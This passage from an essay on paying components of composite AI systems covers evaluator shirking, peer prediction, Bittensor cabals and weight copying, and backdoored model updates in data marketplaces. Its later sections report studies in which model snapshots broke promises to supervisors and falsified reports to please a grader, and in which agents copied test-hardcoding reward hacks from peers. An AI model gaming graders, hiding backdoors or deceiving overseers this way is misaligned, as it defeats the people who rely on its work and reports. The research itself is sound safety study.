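Numerai eventually learns how each stock performed, and in Gauntlet any validator can recompute the loss. The owner of a tax service has no such figure, so someone competent has to read each answer. The third premise of the argument is that these evaluators report honestly.

Evaluators have two reasons not to read the work and score it honestly. Reading costs money, so an evaluator with a flat fee does best by approving everything, as C did. And if a score decides whether a supplier receives 50, the evaluator can sell a good score for up to 50.

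### Why checking stops paying

A bonus for catching bad work does not give evaluators a lasting reason to check. Suppose checking an answer costs an evaluator 1 and the owner pays 50 for each bad answer caught. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 2% of answers are bad. But if evaluators check reliably, suppliers stop sending bad answers and the share of bad answers falls below 2%. The evaluators then stop checking, and suppliers can cheat again.

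Evaluators have little reason to check answers when cheating is rare, a problem blockchain researchers call the Verifier's Dilemma. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves a version for evaluators who report only "success" or "fail". For any fixed rewards, if the rate of cheating is low enough, the expected bonus for catching it doesn't cover the cost of checking. The owner could keep the rate up by planting bad answers, but would first need some answers known to be bad.

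### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays an evaluator according to how its report compares with other evaluators' reports, so nobody needs to know the true score. Bergemann and colleagues used a version of it for their two checkers.

Suppose half of all tax answers are good. Reading an answer carefully costs an evaluator 1 and lets it judge the answer correctly 90% of the time. Evaluators make mistakes independently. The owner pays two evaluators 10 each if they agree. When both read carefully, they agree 82% of the time, so each earns an average of 8.2 − 1 = 7.2. An evaluator that guesses while the other reads agrees only half the time and earns an average of 5, so careful reading by both is an equilibrium.

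But if both evaluators approve everything, they always agree, and each earns 10 without reading anything. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium. Every peer-prediction scheme has at least one, because an evaluator gains nothing from reading if the others' reports don't depend on what they read.

Later schemes try to make these equilibria pay less. Some subtract the rate at which the two evaluators' reports match on *different* answers, so that only agreement about a particular answer earns money. Two evaluators who approve everything match on unrelated answers too, so they earn 0. This doesn't help if the evaluators can coordinate on something cheap to observe, such as length. If half the answers are long and length has nothing to do with quality, the expected earnings are:

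| What both evaluators do | Plain agreement | Agreement minus chance matches |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Approve everything | 10 | 0 |
| Approve long answers, reject short ones | 10 | 5 |

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this problem is general. The result covers every scheme that pays on the basis of reports alone, works for any group of three or more evaluators, and doesn't require the designer to know how their observations are distributed. For each such scheme, there are situations in which all evaluators prefer an equilibrium based on an easily observed signal to the truthful one. This is because judgments of length, for example, could happen to follow the same statistical pattern as judgments of quality. The scheme must then pay the same for both, and evaluators prefer to report length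 because observing it takes no effort.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative reports.

### Checking a few answers against the truth

Gao and colleagues then suppose that the owner can occasionally ask a trusted expert. The owner could have the expert check some answers and use peer prediction for the rest. A simpler option is to pay evaluators a bonus for agreeing with the expert on the checked answers and a constant amount for all others, regardless of what the other evaluators say.

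The simpler scheme makes careful reading a dominant strategy if the owner checks often enough. The minimum probability of a check is the cost of reading an answer divided by the extra pay an evaluator expects on a checked answer from having read it. In the tax example, with an expert who is always right and a bonus of 10, a careful evaluator expects to earn 9 on a checked answer and a lazy one expects to earn 5. Reading costs 1, so the owner has to check at least 1/4 of the answers.

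If the owner also paid for agreement on the unchecked answers, with the correction for chance matches, the owner would have to check more answers, about 48%, before the evaluators preferred the truthful equilibrium. Judging by length earns each evaluator 1.8 more on unchecked answers than reading does, even before counting the effort of reading, and the checks have to make up for that as well. With peer prediction, the owner has to move the whole group away from an arrangement that benefits them all, whereas spot checks alone only have to make reading worthwhile for each evaluator individually. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, spot checking alone never requires more checks than any peer-prediction scheme of this general kind that they knew of.

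The researchers assume that rewards cost the owner nothing, as with grades or points. An owner who pays cash can raise the bonus to 100 and check only 2.5% of the answers, but will still pay an average of 2.25 per answer for reading that costs 1. Even so, this looks like the most practical result for an owner who can judge a little of the work. In an earlier study, they used such a scheme for students grading one another and found that it worked well over three years of a large class.

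Peer prediction may still be useful if the owner arranges the evaluators in layers. Gao and colleagues describe a 2015 proposal in which trusted graders check only the top layer, and each lower layer earns money by agreeing with the layer above. Truthful reporting is then the only equilibrium, provided the checks on the top layer are strong enough and everyone knows which layer they are in.

Rare cheating is also a problem for peer prediction. Many schemes use a logarithmic rule, which pays an evaluator according to the logarithm of the probability that their report implied for the other evaluator's report. That logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *It Takes Two* (2024) points out that if honest checking makes cheating extremely rare, payments depend heavily on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well.

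### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers. They give each answer a score based on how much it helps a third model, called the expert, to predict somebody else's answer:

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the expert gave the target's answer a probability of 0.2 before reading the source's answer and 0.4 afterward, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69. Each participant serves as both source and target for every other participant. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score.

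Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This is compatible with the earlier impossibility result because the assumptions differ. In their model, all parties share the same beliefs about how answers are related, and each participant has only one private answer to report, which leaves out low-effort signals such as length. A second theorem allows the beliefs to differ if there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population, but honesty is then only approximately the best choice.

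In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter judge model that rated the answers directly did worse. Small experts were often better than large ones at exposing deception. A strong expert can predict much of the target's answer without the source, while a weak one relies on the source and so benefits much more from an honest source than from a misleading one.

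The method worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Tax advice requires both reasoning and factual knowledge, so it is hard to guess how well the method would work there.

The method can also fail when several participants lie. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four participants and varied how many lied. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, lying earned less than honesty when one participant lied, but more when two or three did. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty usually still earned more, though results varied when three of the four lied. The theorems cover a participant who lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

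### Yuma Consensus

Bittensor also pays evaluators for agreement, but it counts their votes in proportion to their stake. Its *Yuma Consensus* gives the classic calculation. Each validator *i* holds a share *Sᵢ* of the stake and divides a total weight of 1 among the miners, giving *Wᵢⱼ* to miner *j*.

1. The consensus weight *W̄ⱼ* is the highest weight that validators with at least half the stake support. This is a stake-weighted median.
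2. The protocol clips any higher weight to the consensus, so that validator *i*'s vote counts as min(*Wᵢⱼ*, *W̄ⱼ*). It doesn't raise lower weights.
3. A miner's rank is the stake-weighted sum of these votes, *Rⱼ* = Σᵢ *Sᵢ* min(*Wᵢⱼ*, *W̄ⱼ*). Its share of the miners' pay is *Iⱼ* = *Rⱼ* / Σₖ *Rₖ*.
4. Each validator acquires a bond with each miner, which is a claim on part of the validators' pay. The new bond is the validator's share of the weighted stake behind that miner, Δ*Bᵢⱼ* = *Sᵢ W̃ᵢⱼ* / Σₖ *Sₖ W̃ₖⱼ*. Here *W̃ᵢⱼ* = (1 − β)*Wᵢⱼ* + β min(*Wᵢⱼ*, *W̄ⱼ*), and β is the penalty for exceeding the consensus. At the default, β = 1, only the clipped weight counts.
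5. Bonds change gradually. In the standard setting, each round's bond is 10% the new figure and 90% the previous bond.
6. A validator's share of the validators' pay is the sum over miners of its bond times the miner's share, *Dᵢ* = Σⱼ *Bᵢⱼ Iⱼ*.

Suppose a subnet has two miners, M and N, and honest validators give them weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A cabal, Bittensor's word for a colluding group, owns M and gives the two miners 0.9 and 0.1. Once the bonds have settled, the outcome depends on how much stake the cabal holds:

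| | Cabal has 25% of stake | Cabal has 55% of stake |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus weight for M | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| M's rank | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| M's share of miners' pay | 35% | 86% |
| Cabal's share of validators' pay | 12% | 75% |

With 25% of the stake, the cabal can't push M's rank above 0.3, whereas a stake-weighted average would have given M 0.45. M's share of pay still rises from 30% to 35%, because the protocol clips only high weights and the cabal's low weight on N counts in full. But the cabal loses more than half of its validator income, because the protocol clips most of its weight on M and it has almost no bond with N. If miners and validators each receive half of the total, the cabal gets 23.5%, compared with 27.5% if it had scored honestly.

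If the cabal holds 55% of the stake, its score becomes the consensus. M's rank is 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the honest validators now lose income for disagreeing. Yuma Consensus protects whichever side has the majority, and its formulas don't measure the quality of the work.

### What the simulations guarantee

Bittensor tested these rules in simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators. Honest validators held 60% of the stake, and the cabal chose whatever weights helped it most. Since earnings add to stake, a cabal that earned more than its share of the stake could eventually take over. Bittensor therefore measured how much of the useful work honest miners had to supply for the honest side to keep its 60%.

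That share depended on how much validators' scores varied. Honest miners had to supply 60% of the useful work when scores did not vary, 67% when the standard deviation was 20% of the average score, and 73% when it was 40%. Noisy scores make manipulation harder to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. Bittensor says that real variation is typically between 20% and 40%. At the upper end, it warns of a "40% stake + 30% utility attack", in which a party with 40% of the stake that also does about 30% of the useful work can gradually gain a majority.

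The protection also depends on the settings. With the noisiest scores, removing the penalty on excess weights raises the requirement from 73% to 78%, and paying validators nothing raises it to 82%. Raising the support threshold from half the stake to 60% removes all protection when the honest side holds less than 60%.

These guarantees assume that honest validators hold most of the stake and that their scores are correct apart from random variation. The simulations therefore cover a minority selling scores, but not shirking, because the honest validators in them always do the work.

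### Copying the consensus

In practice, many validators stopped testing the miners. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), from the foundation behind the network, reports that some validators copied other validators' published weights and earned at least as much as those who did the testing.

Opentensor proves that, in a single round with the other validators' reports held fixed, a validator earns the most by reporting the consensus. Raising its weight for a miner increases its bond with that miner, and hence its dividend, until the weight reaches the consensus. The protocol clips any weight above that, so the excess earns nothing. The proof assumes the full penalty. It also assumes that the validator's report doesn't affect miners' pay, which is reasonable for a validator with little stake.

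A copier can earn more than an honest validator. Suppose the consensus for two miners is 0.3 and 0.7. An honest validator with a small stake tests them and, because of ordinary measurement error, reports 0.4 and 0.6. The protocol counts 0.3 and 0.6, so the validator receives only 90% of what a copier with the same stake would get, and it also pays for the tests. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, confirms that large copiers earned higher returns this way than any single honest validator.

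### Hiding the scores

Opentensor's remedy is commit–reveal. A validator first publishes a scrambled version of its weights, which commits it to those weights without disclosing them, and reveals them later. Copiers then see only old weights, which are no longer accurate if the miners' performance has changed.

To test this, Opentensor replayed about two days of network data from May 2024 and added an artificial copier with 5% of the stake on each of 30 subnets. On 20 of them, a long enough delay pushed the copier's dividend per token below the median validator's. On the other 10, no delay of up to about 23 hours was enough. Liu, Yu and Steeves report in *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor* that the delay lowered the copier's relative dividend by 0% to 11%, depending on the subnet.

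A copier can earn less than the median and still have reason to continue. The alternative is to back an honest validator, who by default keeps 18% of the backer's dividend. Copying therefore pays better as long as it earns more than 82% of what honest validators earn, and the copier's dividend stayed above that level on all 30 subnets. Opentensor concluded that copiers would probably remain. The delay also means that the network takes longer to recognize good new miners and may remove them before it does.

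A second change, liquid alpha, adjusts how fast bonds move so that validators gain more from spotting a shift in a miner's performance early. Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) tested it in a small simulation. When one miner's performance jumped by 0.5, liquid alpha cut the dividend share of a copier five rounds behind from 0.0071 to 0.0053. For a jump of 0.1, it cut the share by only 6%, and from the eighth round on it helped the copier. On historical data from eight subnets, it shortened the delay needed to make copying unprofitable, on two of them by more than half. Opentensor left out the subnets on which neither remedy worked.

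Bittensor still uses both methods. Validators now encrypt their weights with a time lock, so the weights become public automatically after a set period. But Bittensor's guide warns that if miners' rankings hardly change over that period, "nothing can prevent weight copying". Weights would be especially easy to copy in a subnet that measures something stable, such as which of several established models gives the best tax advice.

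Yuma Consensus 3, a newer version of the protocol, adjusts the bond between each validator and miner at its own rate. Bittensor says this fixes a fault in the old system, which let validators who had stopped evaluating a miner still collect most of the reward when that miner became relevant again. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide*, validators who spot a promising miner early can now start building up a bond before others do. This pays validators directly for evaluation, because those who copy others' scores can't be the first to spot a miner.

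Each subnet's creator has to switch the new version on. Bittensor's *yuma3_enabled* explains that liquid alpha has no effect without it. In that page's example, a validator with 20% of the stake splits its weight evenly between two miners, while the other validator puts all of its weight on one. The smaller validator receives 20% of the dividends under the classic rules and 14.3% under the new ones, so disagreeing with a large validator can cost more than before. Since an August 2026 update, subnet owners can also choose whether liquid alpha uses the current round's consensus or the previous one's (Bittensor, *The V446 Upgrade*, 2026).

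None of these changes compares a score with the truth. Opentensor did suggest doing so in 2024, by secretly giving validators work of known quality with probability *p* and setting the penalty for a wrong score in proportion to 1/*p*. This is close to the spot checks that Gao and colleagues recommend, but Opentensor left it for future work. It also suggested peer prediction for tasks such as summarizing text, where no true score exists.

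### Stake, pay and performance

Lui and Sun compared stake, reward and performance for validators as well as miners. Their records begin in March 2023 and cover 121,567 wallets. Within individual subnets, the correlations were typically:

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
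| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth much more than quality. The evidence for this is weaker than the numbers suggest.

For validators, the first correlation follows from the protocol, which multiplies each validator's weights by its stake. The second uses "validator trust" as the measure of performance, which is how closely a validator's weights match the consensus, so a perfect copier would score very well. The correlation of 0.50 therefore shows that the network paid for agreement, but doesn't show whether anybody had tested the miners.

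For miners, the performance measure is "trust", which Bittensor defines as the share of a miner's weighted score that remains after clipping. Trust measures how much validators agree about a miner, not the miner's quality. If every validator gives a poor miner the same tiny weight, none of that weight exceeds the consensus, so none is clipped. The miner then has perfect trust but earns almost nothing. One would therefore expect a weak correlation between trust and reward even if the network paid perfectly for quality.

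The formula for miners' pay includes the validators' stake but not the miner's own, so it doesn't explain the correlation between miners' stake and their rewards. Miners may be keeping their earnings as stake, or they may have financial ties to validators, and the correlation is consistent with either explanation.

The figures on concentration are more worrying, because Yuma Consensus relies on an honest majority of stake. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held 51%, and in mid-sized subnets it usually took 1% to 2% of wallets to reach that share. These percentages include miners, who often hold little stake, but even among validators alone, the top 1% held about 66% in the median subnet. A very small group could therefore set the consensus, though the figures don't show that any group did.

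Lui and Sun also recalculated the rewards under several alternative rules. Ignoring the part of any wallet's stake above the 88th percentile raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. Paying miners partly by trust raised the correlation between trust and reward by up to 0.36, but at that point it almost eliminated the link between stake and reward. These calculations assume that nobody would change their behavior under the new rules, but a holder facing a cap could divide the stake among several wallets. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they have an interest in the comparison, although their data are public.

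Their data end the day before the redesign of February 13, 2025. Until then, Maymin explains, a committee voted on how to divide new tokens among subnets. Now each subnet has its own token, which people buy with TAO from an automatic pool. The token's price is the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the number of subnet tokens, and a purchase keeps the product of the two constant. If a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, the price starts at 0.1 TAO. A buyer who pays 250 TAO receives 2,000 tokens at an average price of 0.125 and raises the price to about 0.156. Buying a large stake quickly has therefore become more expensive, but early holders may already have one.

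Nobody appears to have repeated Lui and Sun's measurement under the new rules. Gaspar, who works for a trading firm and owns a business that tracks subnets, reports in *State of Bittensor* that only about 20% of the TAO in circulation was staked to subnets in 2026. This suggests that a minority of token holders take part in choosing subnets and backing their validators, but it doesn't show how well the validators score.

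### Tests of proof of quality

A laboratory test can compare scores with a known answer, which the Bittensor data don't allow. In proof of quality, a scheme for networks that run language models, a few small evaluator models score each output from 0 to 10, and their combined scores determine what to pay. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested the scheme on 2,000 outputs from five language models, each of which answered 200 questions and summarized 200 news articles. As a stand-in for true quality, the researchers measured how many words an output shared with a reference answer. They all work for DGrid AI, which has an interest in such networks.

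Even with no attackers, the evaluators differed widely. The best three had correlations of 0.73 to 0.75 with the measure of quality, a fourth had 0.39, and the fifth had −0.49, so it tended to prefer worse outputs. Averaging all five evaluators' scores gave a correlation of 0.58. Taking the median instead gave 0.75, about as good as the best single evaluator, without having to know which one was best. This supports Bittensor's choice of a median.

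The payments were less successful at identifying the evaluator that preferred worse outputs. Evaluators earned more for being close to the consensus and less for being slow. The bad evaluator still earned 0.50 per job, while the others earned about 0.90, and most of that gap came from its slowness. At the others' speed, it would have earned nearly 0.80.

Tian and colleagues then had some evaluators submit false scores in four ways: adding random noise, raising every score, lowering every score, or making large changes only now and then. With four of the five evaluators malicious, the average payment to the language models changed as follows:

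| Attack | Simple mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% |

The median helped against errors that went in both directions but made coordinated attacks slightly worse. The second result is unsurprising, because at least two of the three evaluators picked for each job were always malicious and could determine the median. The test shows what happens after an honest majority is lost, as in the example of a cabal holding 55% of the stake.

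Tian and colleagues also tried giving each evaluator a trust weight that rose or fell with its record. This method performed almost exactly like the simple mean. An evaluator lost trust only if its score was more than 5 points from the consensus, and typical gaps were around 1 point, so nearly every evaluator's trust rose to the maximum. The consensus also depended on the same trust weights it was supposed to correct. Tian and colleagues suggest adding occasional tasks with more reliable scores, which is another form of spot check.

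All five evaluators could compare each output with the reference answer. They couldn't do this on a live network because, as the follow-up *PoQ-Judge* (2026) notes, users send questions without reference answers. Ready-made evaluators that work without references had correlated poorly, or even negatively, with quality, so *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) treats the design of the quality score as the main bottleneck. *PoQ-Judge* proposes small judge models trained specifically for this work. An owner who wanted one for tax advice would still need a trusted expert to read at least some answers to check whether the judge's scores were any good.

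## When the measure is not what the owner wants

The fourth premise, that the measure tracks what the owner wants, can fail even if every evaluator reads every answer and reports on it honestly, because evaluators report only on what the owner has asked them to score.

### Ten hours and two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents whose work has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of whatever the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right because teachers respond to money, as the supporters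 assumed.

Suppose S's supplier spends ten hours on each batch of tax answers for a fixed fee, and doesn't mind how it divides the hours between accuracy and safety. Time spent on accuracy produces more correct answers, which the owner can measure. Time spent on safety prevents answers that reveal another customer's records or recommend something illegal, but the owner can't measure this effect. If the supplier spends *a* hours on accuracy and *s* on safety, the batch is worth 4 × *a* × *s*. The owner asks for an even split, and the supplier has no reason to refuse.

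Now the owner adds a bonus of 2 for every 10 points of accuracy:

| Hours on accuracy | Hours on safety | Accuracy score | Bonus | Value of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| 7 | 3 | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| 9 | 1 | 90 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

The supplier moves all ten hours to accuracy. This doubles its score and its bonus but makes the batch worthless. A bigger bonus might persuade it to work 14 hours, but all 14 would go to accuracy.

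If the supplier has no other reason to care about safety, even a tiny bonus has this effect. If it would lose 1.5 per hour in reputation by neglecting safety, a bonus of 1 per hour would do no harm, but a bonus of 2 would. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the smaller the bonus should be for any other task that competes for the same time. When the unmeasured task is essential, as here, the best contract can be a fixed wage. VCG instead pays a component the full value of its measured contribution.

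A supplier paid a fixed wage may not do the work, as when C's supplier received a flat fee and approved everything without checking. The 1991 result assumes that the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. This is often true of teachers, but an owner has the least reason to assume it of untrusted suppliers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The owner could pay S's supplier for accuracy and give a separate safety checker a fixed fee. But a separate checker can't enforce some kinds of safety. For example, a checker that blocks answers quoting another customer's file can't stop S's supplier from keeping a copy of the file.

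Another option is to restrict what the component can do. In the 1991 model, employers should restrict outside activities most tightly when they can't measure the work they are paying for. An owner who can't tell whether a component passes on customers' records could run it on a machine with no outside connection. This is probably the better tool for an untrusted supplier, but it isn't a payment rule.

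### Bad measures and unmeasured harm

Holmstrom and Milgrom report that in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to statewide test questions to improve her own performance rating. This is metric gaming, which exploits a flaw in the measure. Promising refunds to win good customer ratings is another example. An owner who discovers the flaw can try to repair the measure, as Numerai did several times.

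Other kinds of harm don't lower a good score. For example, a Gauntlet peer could train a hidden response to a rare phrase into the model while still lowering the loss. Measuring the loss more precisely wouldn't help, because the loss barely reflects the hidden response.

*Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2026) measures this problem in a simulated market where a buyer pays for every model update that passes a filter. Nobody yet runs such a market at scale. Three of the ten sellers trained a hidden behavior into their updates, so that adding a faint pattern to an image would make the model give it a label they had chosen.

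On a set of handwritten characters, a model built from all the updates without a filter labeled 89.0% of ordinary characters correctly, and the hidden pattern worked every time. With a filter called Multi-Krum, which excluded all three attackers, the model labeled 88.0% correctly, and the pattern worked only 5.3% of the time. A buyer who compared the two models on accuracy alone would have chosen the compromised one. On a harder set of photographs, the same filter accepted 59% of the attackers' updates, and accuracy was 19%, compared with 46% without a filter.

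Measuring contributions more carefully didn't solve the problem. Under another filter, MartFL, three of the ten sellers were attackers, yet estimated Shapley values gave them about 49% of the credit for the accepted updates. Song and colleagues treat this as a failure of valuation. The attackers may have scored well partly because half of their training data was ordinary, so their updates could have been useful on ordinary photographs. If so, they had earned some of the credit, and the scoring didn't measure the harm they did.

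### Eurisko's credit thief

A component can also gain by changing the record of who did the work. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes a program that searched for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields ranging from number theory to the design of naval fleets for a game. Each entry had a numerical Worth, up to 1,000, and a record of what had created it. In the fleet game, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the Worth of an energy gun fell from 500 to 100.

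One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth score of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture. Lenat was excited when he examined it, and at first he couldn't see why it scored so well.

Eurisko generated new rules by varying old ones, and H59 was a variation that happened to score well by stealing credit, though nobody had written it to do so. Baum's programs came to profit from errors in the accounts in much the same way. Lenat found the trick hard to prevent because the rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the code to where the rules could not change it.

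The owner of a composite system similarly needs to keep components from altering the record of which one did what. Suppose S's drafts note which retriever supplied each source, and the owner pays retrievers based on those notes. A retriever could then earn more by inserting its name into documents it didn't find. Keeping the record where no component can write to it would prevent this, but it wouldn't help if a retriever supplied useless documents that S cited anyway.

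### Learning what the filter accepts

H59 had access to the whole program. An outside supplier usually sees much less, but payments alone can reveal a lot about a measure.

Song and colleagues tested adaptive sellers against MartFL, a filter that groups similar updates and compares them with a reference computed from the buyer's own data. The sellers were told only whether MartFL had accepted, and so paid for, their latest update. Honest updates vary considerably because sellers have different data. By trial and error, the adaptive sellers learned to submit updates with less random variation than honest ones. After 11 to 20 rounds of learning, MartFL accepted about 60% of their updates.

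This 60% is the sellers' own acceptance rate, not their share of all sales. In the main test, MartFL accepted 62.5% of honest updates and 42.3% of updates from attackers who had not adapted. Learning therefore seems to have made the attackers almost as successful as honest sellers. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two runs with three adaptive sellers. A second filter, FLTrust, accepted the adaptive sellers' updates from the first round onward, so they had nothing to learn.

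Song and colleagues calculate that an adaptive seller breaks even after about 31 rounds. Their formula appears to subtract the income lost during the learning period twice, first by leaving it out of the seller's earnings and then by counting it as a cost. A seller with no other costs would be in profit as soon as its first update was accepted.

The filter's bias toward regular updates also hurts honest sellers. When they added random noise to protect the privacy of their data, MartFL accepted 37% of their updates instead of 64%, and 67% of attackers' updates instead of about 42%. Paying for the wrong thing can also change who is willing to supply the owner. In a test where honest sellers could leave the market but attackers always stayed, only attackers remained by the end of five tasks if honest sellers left after two unpaid rounds in a row. If honest sellers tolerated five unpaid rounds,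 attackers made up 39% of the market, up from 30% at the start.

### Models that follow the grader

A supplier may unintentionally deliver a model that games the measure. Developers who use reinforcement learning often have an automated grader score the model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that optimizes for the grader's score behaves exactly like one that optimizes for the developer's goals.

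Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its developer's leadership. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should try to finish the task at any cost and the second should be honest.

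Højmark and colleagues applied this method to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, taken without any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its programming task. It broke the promise this often:

| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
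|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The team also tested preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is better. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. But in the four sets that the team examined most closely, the increase was clear in two and mixed in two.

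Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained some models to cheat on tests, and these models followed the grader even more. For one style preference, this training raised the average difference from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion article, gives a simpler example. A user asked a late snapshot of the model for a random odd number. The request also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

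The snapshots had no safety training, so these percentages don't show how often a released model would break a promise. The invented documents also had side effects, since both copies of the early snapshot broke promises less often than the original. But the trend matters to any owner whose suppliers train their models on the score that determines their pay. A language model has no use for money, but training on the score can make it respond to the score as an incentive, even where the owner would want something else.

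Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, report that reinforcement learning can make an agent pursue a visible balance or score at the expense of its real task, including in areas outside its training. A supplier would therefore probably do better to hide the day's earnings from its model.

### Cheating that spreads

Components of a composite system also see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when that work includes a successful cheat. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna.

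Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned that wrong answer.

In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". The results below come from several of these experiments:

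| What the agent could see | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated more often on their next problem, where the record was empty. Their rate was 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

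A cheat in the record may show agents that cheating is allowed, show them how to pass, or both. Agents often mentioned that the cheat had been accepted when they explained their reasoning, which suggests they took it as permission. But a third of agents copied cheats that a reviewer had mostly rejected. They are very unlikely to have thought those cheats were approved, so the demonstration probably matters too.

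Agents also cheated without an example to copy. When lone agents were told in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. This is awkward for payment rules because incentive theory assumes that the owner announces how the measure works, and here the announcement increased cheating.

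Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% were cheating by the end. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

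It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

The experiments were harsher than most paid work, because honest agents could never pass. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents that picked up bad behavior from others may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Still, an owner who tests each component alone could easily miss behavior that appears only when components share their work.

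### Random audits and penalties

The standard reply is that a rough measure is enough if the owner also inspects a small random sample of the work thoroughly and penalizes any supplier whose work fails. This follows the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that cheating is unprofitable if the expected penalty exceeds the gain.

In the ten-hour example, S's supplier gains 10 per batch by moving its time from safety to accuracy. Suppose an expert examines 2% of the batches and always notices the neglect. The supplier then breaks even on average if the penalty per detected batch is 10 / 0.02 = 500, and loses if it is higher.

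But an anonymous supplier can disappear instead of paying, so the owner can count only on money the supplier has already deposited. With a deposit of 100, the owner has to audit at least 10 / 100 = 10% of the batches. At the original rate of 2%, the supplier could expect to cheat on 50 batches before an audit, gaining 500 and losing only the deposit of 100.

If the expert misses half of the neglect, either the penalty must double to 1,000 or, with the deposit of 100, the audit rate must double to 20%.

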